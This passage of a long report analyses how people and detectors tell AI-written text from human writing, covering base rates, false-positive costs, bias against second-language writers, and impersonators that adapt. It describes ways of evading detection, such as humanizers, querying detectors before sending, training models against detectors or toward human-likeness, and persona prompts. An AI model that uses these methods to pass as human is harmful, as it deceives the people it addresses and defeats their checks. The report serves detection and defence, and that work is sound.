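If a change in criterion alone raised misses from 7% to 30%, the criterion moved by about 0.95 standard deviations. With the same shift, the even-handed judge from the first section would catch 46% of AIs instead of 80%, while false positives would fall from 20% to 4%. Some shift is reasonable when impostors are rare. No one appears to have tested how far professionals shift in that situation, but Köbis's participants leaned towards "authentic" even though they knew that half the videos were fake. Wolfe's group found that short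 bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback could counter the effect of rarity, so employers might try mixing known AI cases into staff training.

Removing time pressure doesn't guarantee better answers. The Finnish Turing test had no time limit, and Segersven and Henttonen recorded 178 verdicts over the course of the games. Longer conversations made judges more willing to choose but hardly more accurate. They were undecided in 24% of all verdicts but only 8% of final ones, and when they did decide, they were right 49% of the time overall and 52% at the end.

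Extra time helps more at work, where a judge can use it to call the supposed sender or ask a colleague. A deadline, or a scammer who insists on an immediate answer, can prevent those checks.

### Too much suspicion

A judge who worries about missing an impostor may start accusing real people. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) compared how well hearing participants and deaf and hard-of-hearing participants judged video deepfakes with sound. Hearing participants were 88% accurate, and deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were 76% accurate. The difference came mainly from authentic clips, because the deaf and hard-of-hearing group called about 30% of them fake. That group had a sensitivity (d') of 1.47 and a criterion of −0.20, which indicates a bias towards answering "fake".

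With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, that group would have called about 23% of authentic clips fake, but its accuracy would have risen by less than one percentage point. When half of the cases are fake, moderate over-suspicion hardly affects accuracy, so an employer who looks only at accuracy could easily miss it.

A vague sense that something is wrong may also be useless as evidence. PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* describes a test with videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, 33% of people who saw a deepfake among the clips noticed something unusual, compared with 34% of those who saw only genuine clips. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so noticing something unusual should not have changed anyone's opinion about whether they had seen a deepfake.

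A judge's confidence is somewhat more useful. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found that people were less certain when they were wrong, more so for faces than for voices. A bank employee's certainty about a caller's voice may therefore deserve less weight than the same certainty about a photograph.

Widespread suspicion can also help dishonest people. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* describes the "liar's dividend", in which someone dismisses a genuine but damaging video as a deepfake. In ordinary workplaces, rewarding staff only for the impostors they catch could encourage false accusations, because staff may gain from an extra accusation and lose nothing if the person they accuse is real.

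## Base rates, the cost of errors and where to set the threshold

A recruiter who labels an applicant AI needs to know how likely that label is to be right. This depends on the recruiter's hit rate and false-positive rate, and on the base rate, which is the share of applicants who are AI. When impostors are rare, even a good judge may accuse far more real people than machines. Whether to act on the label depends on that likelihood and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

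### How often a flag is right

Suppose that AI wrote 1,000 of 100,000 messages, and that a judge flags 92.7% of the AI messages and 4% of the human ones. These are the average rates of the expert readers in the first test by Russell and colleagues. The judge flags 927 AI messages and 3,960 human ones, so only 19% of the flags are right. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). If p is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

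PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The numerator is the share of all cases that the judge flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that the judge flags, correctly or not. The table compares this judge with a detector that has a 97% hit rate and a 0.01% false positive rate, close to Gemini 4 Carbon's results in the tests by Desai and colleagues.

| Share of cases that are AI | PPV of one expert's flag | PPV of the detector's flag |
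|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 96% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 72% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 19% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 49% |

Dividing H by F gives the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is about 23 for the expert and 9,700 for the detector. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if there are fewer than that many humans for every AI.

The reliability of a "human" verdict also depends on the base rate. If nine in ten applicants were AI, about 41% of those the expert passed as human would be AI.

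People easily confuse the false-positive rate with the chance that a flag is wrong. In the blog post *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the organiser of a community for romance readers takes a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being human. If the detector catches 97% of AI texts, that is about right when half the texts are AI, but when only one text in 1,000 is AI, about one flag in eleven is wrong. The organiser describes an "onslaught" of unlabelled AI books, so the mistake may do little harm there, but it would matter more where AI books are rare.

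Percentage scores can be misread in a similar way. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that "98% AI-generated" might be a probability, an estimate of how many sentences look AI-written, or a rescaled score. Even a genuine probability depends on the mix of texts used to calibrate the detector. If 98% is correct for a collection that is half AI-written, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 49. In a class where AI wrote one essay in 100, the same evidence would give only a 33% chance that AI wrote the essay.

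### How uncertain a tiny error rate is

The majority vote of Russell's five experts flagged none of 150 human articles. If the panel's true false-positive rate is F, its chance of making no errors on n human articles is (1 − F)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when F is about 3/n, so finding no errors in 150 articles is compatible with a true rate of up to 2%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reported a "zero false positive rate" for Pangram and GPTZero after finding no errors on 200 human texts. Likewise, either detector's true rate could have been 1.5%.

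The panel caught 99.3% of AI articles. If one message in 1,000 were AI-written, all of the panel's flags would be correct at a false-positive rate of zero, 62% at a rate of 0.06% (the rate expected if the experts' mistakes were independent), and about 5% at a rate of 2%. A test with 150 human articles is too small to distinguish between these rates.

Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts as AI. A similar calculation, which adds the chance of exactly one error, gives an upper limit of about 0.05% for its false positive rate. If one case in 1,000 is AI, a flag would be right 66% of the time at that upper limit, compared with 91% at the observed rate. If one case in 10,000 is AI, it would be right 16% of the time, compared with 49%.

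Showing that a false positive rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 human texts with no errors. Pangram's makers tested version 4 on a million web texts and found a rate of 0.0041%. Kharisma gives their margin of error as 0.0032% to 0.0050%. A standard calculation for 41 errors in a million gives a slightly wider range, 0.0029% to 0.0056%, but either range is narrow enough to be useful.

These limits account only for chance, and assume that future cases resemble the test texts. Desai and colleagues left 2,002 human documents out of their false-positive test because they suspected that machine translation had affected some of them. That makes sense for measuring errors on purely human English, but an employer can't leave out such messages. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. AI may have written some of them. If people wrote them all, and the 0.5%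 rate applied generally, a flag would be right only 16% of the time when one case in 1,000 is AI.

### The threshold depends on the action

Let q be the probability that a case is AI once the judge has seen the evidence. Acting against it costs (1 − q) × (cost of a false positive) on average, and doing nothing costs q × (cost of a miss). Acting is therefore better when the odds, q/(1 − q), exceed the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a miss. Those odds equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the prior odds, p/(1 − p), so the judge should act when

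likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a miss)

Landy derives the same rule from the value of each possible outcome. Here, the "cost" of an error is how much worse it is than the correct decision, taking into account any downsides of the correct decision.

Suppose that one payment request in 10,000 is fraudulent, that each successful fraud costs a company $500,000, and that a $50 telephone check always exposes it. The threshold for making the call is a likelihood ratio of 9,999 × 50/500,000, or about 1. Evidence with a ratio of 1 favours neither answer, so the check is worth making even on an ordinary request. The expected loss leads to the same conclusion, because a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $500,000 costs $50 on average, the same as the call. If mistakenly refusing a request costs $20,000 in lost business, the company needs a ratio of about 400 to refuse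 it outright. The table adds a one-day delay that costs $1,000.

| Action | Cost if the request is genuine | Likelihood ratio needed | Probability of fraud at that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone check | $50 | 1 | 0.01% |
| One-day delay | $1,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Refusal | $20,000 | 400 | 3.8% |

A fraud would cost the company 25 times as much as a mistaken refusal, so it should refuse a request even when the request is 96% likely to be genuine. An employee who refuses only when fraud seems more likely than not is using far too high a threshold.

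The same flag can justify one action and not another. If expert flags were as informative about payment requests as about Russell's articles, their ratio of 23 would justify a delay but not a refusal. The detector's ratio of 9,700 would justify either. If its false-positive rate is really 0.05%, the ratio is 1,940, which would still justify either, but at 0.5% it drops to 194, which is too low for a refusal. The right threshold therefore depends on the action rather than the detector, and a company that uses a detector's default setting for every decision will get some of them wrong.

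A detector's default cut-off can be very poor. GLTR is an open tool that scores how predictable each word is. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that raising GLTR's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.95 lowered its false-positive rate from 99.3% to 0.05%.

A judge's skill determines how often the evidence is strong enough to justify a drastic action. In the basic bell-curve model, a judge with a d' of 1.68 would see evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 400 in only about 0.3% of frauds, while a judge with a d' of 3.2 would see it in about 39%. The less skilled judge can hardly ever justify a refusal on impressions alone, but can still use them to choose which requests to check.

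The check then provides new evidence. Suppose that 95% of impostors fail it, along with 5% of genuine customers. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 19. If it is independent of the expert's flag, their combined ratio is about 440, which is enough for a refusal. Landy's example of airport baggage is similar. Bombs are rare, which favours a strict criterion, but missing one would be disastrous, and a false alarm only leads to a closer search of the suitcase.

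The ratios in this example must compare fraudulent requests with genuine ones, not AI text with human text. Suppose AI writes 95% of fraudulent requests and 30% of genuine ones. Even if a detector never mistook human text for AI text, its flag would raise the odds of fraud only about threefold, which is too little to justify a delay.

A company can also get the formula wrong by counting only its own losses. The $20,000 for a mistaken refusal leaves out the customer's losses. Another approach is to limit the false-positive rate directly. Pangram's *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* quotes research by Jabarian and Imas that uses a "policy cap" of 0.5%. A cap limits the risk to each honest writer, however common AI is, but most flags can still be wrong. If one case in 1,000 is AI, a detector that catches 97% of AI cases and has a false-positive rate of 0.5% would be right in only 16% of the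 cases it flags.

### Why base rates are hard to know

Base rates can change quickly. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy that prohibited AI writing. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

That 56% is the share GPTZero flagged, and the true share may be different. If a share s of cases is flagged, the base rate is

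p = (s − F) / (H − F)

GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants from before ChatGPT. The researchers could not measure what share of AI-written applications it catches, because they did not know who had used AI. If it catches 95% of applicants who submit AI-written essays, about 59% of later applicants submitted them; if it catches 80%, about 70% did.

The correction works much worse when AI is rare. Suppose an expert flags 4.5% of incoming messages. If the expert's false-positive rate is 4%, the corrected estimate is that about 0.6% of the messages are AI. At 3.3%, the other rate Russell and colleagues give for their experts, the estimate more than doubles to 1.3%. At 5%, it becomes negative. Judges can't reliably estimate a base rate that is well below their false-positive rate.

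The admissions figures also describe real applicants who used AI to write, not impostors. A company can count the fraud cases someone noticed to estimate a base rate, but successful impersonators may never appear in its records.

Impostors can also change the base rate by going where checks are weak. If a company telephones to confirm requests sent by email but not those made through its website, fraudsters who learn this will use the website. Suppose the base rate there rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. With the same costs as before, the ratio needed for a refusal falls from 400 to 40, and staff who still use the old threshold will let through frauds they should stop. The telephone checks will find almost no fraud and may look like a waste of money, even though they drove the fraudsters away.

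Even with good data, someone has to choose which group's base rate to use. GPTZero flagged 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. If these were the true base rates, an admissions officer who used a separate rate for each group would need about 3.6 times as much evidence to accuse a domestic applicant as an international one. This might reduce the total number of errors, but an honest international applicant would face a greater risk of a false accusation because of what other international applicants did. Using a single threshold for everyone avoids that but loses some accuracy.

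### Who gets falsely accused

If an employer runs 250 emails a year from each person through a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and its errors are independent, an honest writer has about a 2.5% chance of at least one false flag. At 0.05%, the chance is about 12%. The errors may instead fall repeatedly on people whose normal style resembles AI.

Early detectors mistook human writing for AI far more often when the writer was using a second language. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. If AI had written half of the essays in each group and the detectors had caught all of those, 95% of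 the flags on American essays would have been correct, compared with 62% on TOEFL essays.

Many detectors of the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. Schnell recounts that when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors' false-positive rate fell to 11.6%.

Newer commercial detectors appear to have largely fixed this problem. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, report that Pangram flagged none of the same 91 essays, none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities. They concluded that Pangram was not biased. The larger sets are much better evidence than the 91 essays, which alone are compatible with a false positive rate of about 3%. Some errors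 evidently remained, because Pangram (2026) lists fewer false positives on non-native English as an improvement in version 3.3.

GPTZero reports no false positives on 10,402 student essays, including 914 by English learners and 1,172 by students with disabilities. The full set is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.03%, but the limit for the English learners alone is about 0.33%. The evidence for a detector's overall rate can therefore be much stronger than the evidence for the people most likely to suffer from its errors.

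These figures come from the companies themselves, but the admissions study offers some outside support. It found no evidence that false positives were more common for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

The bias may also depend on the language. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) found that essays by learners of Czech were less predictable than those by native pupils. A small vocabulary makes writing more predictable, but grammatical errors make it less so, and Czech's complicated word endings give learners many chances to make them. None of the three kinds of detector they tested was systematically biased against learners. The type of text mattered far more. A simple word-frequency detector flagged 9% of learners' essays and 6% of native pupils', but 80% of university thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT.

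Free detectors can still wrongly flag much of what second-language writers write. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to a professional editing service. On those from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so it can't show how many of the false positives came from writing in a second language. Poor default cut-offs probably explain some of them. GLTR flagged 99.9% of the manuscripts, but at a low cut-off it flags nearly all human text.

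The study's clearest result is that human editing moved the false-positive rates of two detectors in opposite directions. After an editor revised the manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose from 25% to 32%, while MAGE's fell from 17% to 8%. A writer who pays for help with English therefore can't know whether the editing will make a detector more or less likely to flag their work as AI-generated.

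Autistic people have also reported frequent false accusations. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut longer posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is small, the forum is only a rough guide to who is autistic, and some of the posts could have been AI-generated. The study also can't show whether current detectors have the same bias.

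People can make false accusations without using a detector. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey relied on self-reports, and the difference could reflect teachers' suspicions as well as any detection software.

The masters' programme did not screen essays with detectors, but its admissions officers may still have penalised applicants they suspected of using AI. In an experiment, five officers rated essays from a set of 100, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Their AUROC was 0.70, and about a third of the essays they thought were probably AI had been classified as human by GPTZero. They also gave suspected essays lower marks for quality, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted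 for an automated measure of quality and for GPTZero's classification. An honest applicant could lose marks this way without being accused, and so without a chance to respond.

Nobody seems to have measured whether skilled human detectors treat second-language writers fairly. Russell's experts had a 4% false-positive rate on professionally edited American articles, but the rate could be quite different for a job application from someone still learning English.

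## What happens when the impersonator adapts

The hit rates behind these thresholds come from AI texts that researchers collected for a test. When a message gets flagged, the operator of a real impersonator can change the next one and keep whichever changes get messages accepted. The AI curve then moves towards the human curve, and a d' from last year overstates how well the judge does today.

The even-handed judge from the first section has a d' of 1.68 and labels 80% of AI cases and 20% of human cases as AI. If impersonators close the gap between AI and human cases by one standard deviation, d' falls to 0.68. The judge's criterion and false-positive rate stay the same, but the hit rate drops to 44%. More than half of the impostors now get through. Yet when 10% of cases are AI, the share of all cases that the judge flags falls only from 26% to about 22%, which looks like a small decline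 in the number of impostors. The judge could discover the drop in hit rate only by testing on known AI cases as recent as the impostors.

An AI impersonator can also come to seem more human to judges than real people do. A persona prompt, for example, led interrogators to pick GPT-4.5 over real people as the human.

### What the opponent knows and can do

An impersonator that knows the clues experts look for can try to avoid them. Russell and colleagues gave o1-pro a guide to those clues. The model's writing then fooled one reader completely but not the panel of five, so the guide evidently didn't cover everything the other readers noticed.

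An impersonator can imitate samples of human writing instead of working from a list of cues. When Epoch AI had models imitate particular authors, the detector Originality.ai missed 18% of the imitations, more than Pangram or GPTZero. Pangram missed 1% of the imitated fiction, 4% of the blog posts and 25% of the scientific prose. It missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro. For an employer who mostly reads technical writing, a detector's miss rate can therefore be far higher than its average.

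An opponent who can query the detector can also test messages before sending them and hold back those that fail. Published hit rates don't account for this. If a detector catches 97% of drafts and each draft is an independent try, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Drafts by one model share many traces, so the real chance is probably lower. Even so, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) reported in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that an attacker with five queries could fool most of the detectors they tested. An editor is harder to query, because each attempt takes days and a rejection seldom comes with reasons.

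The most capable opponent trains a model against the detector, using its verdicts as feedback. Masrour, Emi and Spero (*DAMAGE*, 2025) did this to their own detector at Pangram and found that it still worked. They had trained the detector on text from many humanizers, and that training generalized to the new attack. But this was a single attack by the company's own staff, and an outsider with more time or money might do better.

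Some opponents want a detector to flag human writing as AI-generated. A developer can build a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into a model's output. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an attacker could learn enough about a watermark to write text by hand that a detector would attribute to the model. This could be used to discredit a developer, or perhaps to frame a rival. A flag is therefore weaker evidence when someone other than the supposed author had a reason to trigger it.

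### A limit that applies to every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also worked out a limit on how well any detector could do, which depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. TV is the largest value that any rule for labelling texts could achieve for its hit rate minus its false-positive rate. It is 0 if humans and AIs produce exactly the same texts equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

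It follows that a detector's hit rate can't exceed its false-positive rate plus TV. Drawing that line on the ROC plot, capping it at 100% and measuring the area underneath gives

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.3, the upper limit on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755. In the basic bell-curve model, a TV of 0.3 corresponds to a d' of 0.77 and an AUROC of about 0.71, so even an ideal judge would fall short of the limit.

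Detectors catch fewer AI texts when the false-positive rate must be low. With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.3 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 31% of AI texts, and in the bell-curve model the best one would catch about 6%. Catching 90% at that false-positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The formula holds for both human judges and software, but it doesn't give the size of TV. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV would shrink as models improved. There are too many possible texts to measure it directly, so they sorted tokens into five groups and compared the resulting sequences. By that measure, larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human writing than smaller ones.

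Models have improved enormously since then, but ordinary AI text is still easy to detect. Any detector's performance sets a minimum for TV, and Pangram 4.1's results in the tests by Desai and colleagues put that minimum at about 0.97 for those documents. The argument seems to have overlooked that developers train models to be useful assistants as well as to imitate people, and the assistant training gives models habits of their own. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) concludes that commercial detectors respond more to traces of that training than to any fixed property of machine text.

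So the limit matters mainly when an impersonator tries to remove those traces, and nobody knows how small they could make TV.

### Evidence from many messages

A judge often has more than one message to examine. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a small difference between human and AI text becomes detectable with enough samples. They gave the example of a social media account with a long history of posts.

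Suppose a judge has a d' of only 0.27 on a single message, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.58. If the judge adds up the evidence from n independent messages, the gap between the human and AI averages grows n times, while the standard deviation grows only √n times. So

d' for n messages = d' for one message × √n

With 25 messages, d' is 0.27 × 5 = 1.35, and the AUROC is 0.83. This doesn't contradict the limit, because TV depends on the evidence available. In the bell-curve model, TV is about 0.11 for one of these messages and 0.50 for all 25 together.

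The difficulty is the word "independent". A person who writes stiffly in one email will probably write stiffly in the next. Further emails then show more precisely how this person writes, without showing whether people who write that way are machines. The formula for pooling several judges applies here too, with ρ now standing for the correlation between messages from the same source:

| Number of messages | d' if independent | d' if ρ = 0.1 | d' if ρ = 0.3 |
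|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 1.35 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 2.70 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 keeps d' below 0.86, however many messages arrive. In a second theorem, Chakraborty and colleagues show that detection remains possible with dependent samples but takes more text. But the theorem assumes that the samples fall into groups, such as topics, that are independent of one another. A writer's lasting habits appear in every topic, so the assumption fails in the case an editor faces.

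The experiments support the general idea less firmly than they appear to. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. In the bell-curve model, a second independent passage would raise it only to about 0.81, so much of the gain probably came from something else, perhaps how the researchers paired passages for training. Automatic paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15%, but longer texts remained easier to detect.

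Accumulating evidence also helps only if the judge reads it correctly. If a judge takes slang as proof of humanity but the machine uses more slang than people do, a longer conversation makes the error worse. An opponent can also limit the evidence by dropping each false identity after a few messages. A single essay or cover letter provides no further samples.

### Humanizers and retrained detectors

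Commercial humanizers let people disguise AI text without knowing which cues give it away. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested one called Undetectable AI, version 11, against the detectors Pangram and GPTZero. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite published abstracts or compose new ones from the articles. Before humanizing, Pangram missed under 3% of the newly composed abstracts and GPTZero missed about 15%. Both missed more of the rewritten ones. After humanizing, Pangram missed 96.6–98.5% of all the AI versions and GPTZero missed about 96%.

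When the impersonator adapts, a pass loses much more of its value than a flag does. If Pangram misses 2.7% of new AI abstracts, a verdict of "human" divides the odds that AI wrote an abstract by about 37. If it misses 96.6%, the same verdict lowers those odds by only about 3%. But if its false-positive rate is 0.01%, each of the few remaining flags would still multiply the odds by about 340. A judge who expects humanizers should therefore still take flags seriously but stop treating a pass as reassurance.

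The audit included a general-purpose model, GPT-5 Nano, as a third detector. The humanizer did not help text evade it, and its miss rate fell slightly, from 35% to 31% on the older abstracts. However, it was already a poor detector, flagging 47% of human abstracts from before ChatGPT as AI-written.

These results seem impossible to square with others in which detectors coped well with humanized text. The table shows how much the tests differed.

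| Test | Detector | Source of the humanized text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, early 2025 | Pangram | o1-pro, told to avoid AI clues | 97% caught |
| The same | GPTZero | The same | 46% caught |
| Pangram's own test, August 2025 | Pangram | 20 tools | 90–100% caught, depending on the tool |
| Karr and colleagues, August 2026 | Pangram 3.2 | Undetectable AI v11 | 1.5–3.4% caught |
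| The same | GPTZero | The same | About 4% caught |
| Pangram's own test, July 2026 | Pangram 4 | 13 tools | 98.8% caught |

The figures for Russell's articles and the 20 tools come from Pangram (2025), and the figure for Pangram 4 comes from The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. In 2025, Undetectable AI was the hardest of the 20 tools to detect, but Pangram still caught 90.3% of its output. Either the humanizer had changed a lot by the time of Karr's audit, or its settings and the academic abstracts made detection harder.

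The detector in the audit, Pangram 3.2, was also no longer the latest. It dates from 27 February (Thai, 2026, *Introducing Pangram 3.2*). In May the company replaced it with version 3.3, which caught more humanized text and more text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026). Pangram 4 followed, but nobody has published a test of either newer version on Karr's abstracts, so we can't tell how much the retraining would have helped.

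*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), a later audit, gives some idea of the situation in October 2026. It used a public leaderboard that runs 11 humanizers on 33 AI-written texts and records scores from seven commercial detectors. On average, the detectors gave Undetectable AI's output only a 13% probability of being human. For nine of the other tools, the average was between 60% and 96%. Detectors had apparently become better at recognising output from Undetectable AI, which had evaded them in Karr's audit, but most of its competitors still got through. The leaderboard used essays, emails and news articles instead of abstracts, which may explain part of the change.

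Whether a detector "works on humanized text" depends on the detector's version, the humanizer and the month. Even an answer that specifies all three describes the recent past, because a humanizer's maker can test an update against the current detector before releasing it, while the detector's maker can collect and train on the new output only after the release.

Retraining can also increase false positives. Pangram says that some of its internal models catch humanized text almost perfectly, but that it doesn't release them because they flag more human writing. In signal detection terms, the company has chosen a strict criterion and accepts the misses. It also says that most of the humanized text it misses is so garbled that a reader would notice. If so, a person working with the detector could catch most of what it misses, but Karr and colleagues did not check the quality of the text that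 got past Pangram in their audit.

New kinds of detector may help as well. Wang and colleagues tested Jev, a general model built to choose between stated options, on passages by US government agencies, AI rewrites of them, and humanized versions of those rewrites. Jev's AUROC was 0.94 for the plain rewrites and 0.86 for the humanized ones, so humanizing reduced d' from about 2.2 to 1.6. Four older detectors had AUROCs of 0.65–0.69 on the humanized versions. At its default cut-off, Jev wrongly labelled 24% of the human originals as AI. With the cut-off adjusted to reduce that false-positive rate to 5%, it detected 57% of the humanized texts.

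Two of the older detectors, which rely on token probabilities, detected the humanized versions more easily than the plain rewrites. They scored below 0.4 on rewrites by 2026 models, which means they usually rated the AI version as more human than the original. A change that hides a text from one detector can expose it to another, so an impersonator who doesn't know which detector the judge uses can't be sure whether a change will help.

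### What humanizing does to the facts

Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in accuracy, and checked whether humanizing tools preserved numbers, names and quoted passages. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one such item in 35–65% of the 20 documents that contained any.

Many of those changes were harmless. Most affected words in quotation marks, and 9 of the 15 quoted passages were sample phrases, terms or rhetorical questions rather than anyone's actual words. When the researchers counted only numbers and names, the tools altered something in 11–58% of documents, and 10 of the 11 tools did so in at least a fifth of documents. The researchers used a program to find the changes and other AI systems to check it, but no human checked it. In the second check, 26 of 31 reported changes were real. The program also missed some changes, such as when advice to rest two or three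 days before an event became advice to "take it easy the day before".

Such slips may help a judge who knows the subject. Most of the specialists in earlier experiments got little help from content errors, but they were reading text straight from a model. Other humanizers leave odd synonyms, as in a student essay Pangram mentions about "Martin Luther Ruler, Jr." Pangram also warns that people writing in a second language sometimes make similar mistakes, so a strange phrase alone is poor grounds for an accusation.

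Factual errors may not remain a useful cue. An open humanizer that Wang and colleagues tested kept at least 97% of numbers and names. The tools that best evaded detectors also did not clearly make more errors. The correlation between keeping facts and evading detection was −0.46, with a margin of error that includes zero. If tools can evade detection without losing accuracy, their makers can improve both.

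### Training a model to seem human

In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) changed how a model converses, whereas humanizers rewrite finished text. They wanted more natural chatbots for uses such as training doctors, but their work shows how a test for detecting AI can be used to make AI harder to detect.

The researchers began with 557 of the Turing-test games collected by Jones and Bergen. GPT-5 guessed which witness in each game was human and gave its reasons, which the researchers condensed into a list of traits. They then fitted a formula that turns ratings on 16 of these traits into a score for human-likeness. The score classified individual witnesses with 77% accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.91 on medical conversations from a different study.

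The researchers next used the score as a reward, training seven open models to prefer the more human-sounding of two dialogues. The final training runs for all seven took 48.5 hours of GPU time. The researchers tested one of the trained models by having 69 people play a doctor, chat with two AI patients at a time, and say which seemed more human. The trained model won 61.8% of its comparisons, the same model without the training won 53.6%, and GPT-4o-mini won 34.3%.

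That is a modest gain, with only about 200 comparisons per model. More importantly, no human patient took part. People chose which of two machines seemed more human, so the result doesn't show how often anyone would mistake the trained model for a person. It does show that an opponent doesn't need a theory of what makes people sound human to get started, only transcripts in which judges tried to tell people from machines, along with the right answers.

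Publishing such transcripts helps both impersonators and the people trying to detect them. Hager and colleagues, for example, used games from the same collection to compare detectors. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their method for impersonation and say there is no direct way to prevent this.

As a side effect of the training, the model's scores on several traits varied less from one dialogue to the next than they had before. This could help a judge, because real people differ more than that. Each conversation may seem more human while the whole set seems less so.

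### Which cues last

Slang, typing errors and short replies were once reasonable signs of a human, but a single instruction can now make an AI produce all of them. In 2004 the computer scientist Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled the same problem in spam filtering as a game. The spammer makes the easiest changes that will get a message through, and a good filter is designed to allow for them. It relies less on words that a spammer can easily swap.

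Economists have a more exact account of which cues survive. In 1973 Michael Spence showed that a signal can separate two kinds of job applicant if it costs one kind less than the other. For impersonation, the condition is

cost to an honest person < gain from being accepted < cost to an impostor

Suppose a magazine pays $300 for an article and asks writers for their interview recordings. A reporter who did the interviews can send them at almost no cost. If faking convincing recordings costs $400, an impostor who is after the fee won't try. Once software can fake them for $5, the request no longer separates impostors from honest reporters. A check that relies on fakes being expensive therefore has to be reviewed whenever the tools improve.

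The size of the gain matters too. A fraudster who hopes for $500,000 will spend $400 on the same recordings. So cues that protect a magazine can fail at a bank, and high stakes make the judge's task harder regardless of the judge's effort.

Karr and colleagues recommend checking drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation of the work, alongside any detector score. Pangram sells a tool that replays how someone wrote a document and shows whether they pasted large parts of it. Honest writers who work in software that records revisions produce this evidence without extra effort, while an impostor has to invent a plausible history. But an AI agent that can operate a word processor could produce one, so the difference in effort is probably shrinking. Writers who draft on paper or in another program would also look suspicious.

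A long public record is harder to fake, provided that someone else kept it. An impostor can put an early date on a text but can't now add a copy to a library's archive from 2015. But the archived copy shows only that the named writer exists, and an impostor can use that writer's name, as happened to Caroline Williams.

Other cues keep working because the impersonator can't see them. An impersonator who has read a journalist's published articles may not know that she always signs off the same way in emails to her editor. The cue stops working if someone steals the emails.

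If a company keeps a cue secret, outside researchers can't measure the cue's false-positive rate, and an applicant rejected because of it can't contest the decision. Explaining the decision is fairer to that applicant, but impostors can learn from the explanation what to change. One compromise is to use secret cues only to choose which cases to check, and to base the decision on the result of a check the company can explain.

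The last group of cues appears only when many cases are compared. An operator can make each message look ordinary, but usually can't see what honest applicants have written and so can't tell whether a batch of fake applications stands out. The recurring phone numbers that The Markup's hiring editor noticed are one example, and the loss of variety in the model trained by Hasan and colleagues could be another.

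Suppose a quarter of honest applicants answer a question in 80 to 100 words, and ten applications that share a phone number all fall in that range. Ten unconnected honest applicants would all do so about one time in a million. That figure applies only if the editor selects the ten by phone number before looking at length. In a pile of 400 honest applications, about 100 answers would be between 80 and 100 words long, so an editor who searched for ten of similar length would find them.

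## Fraud by cloned voices, faces and false applicants

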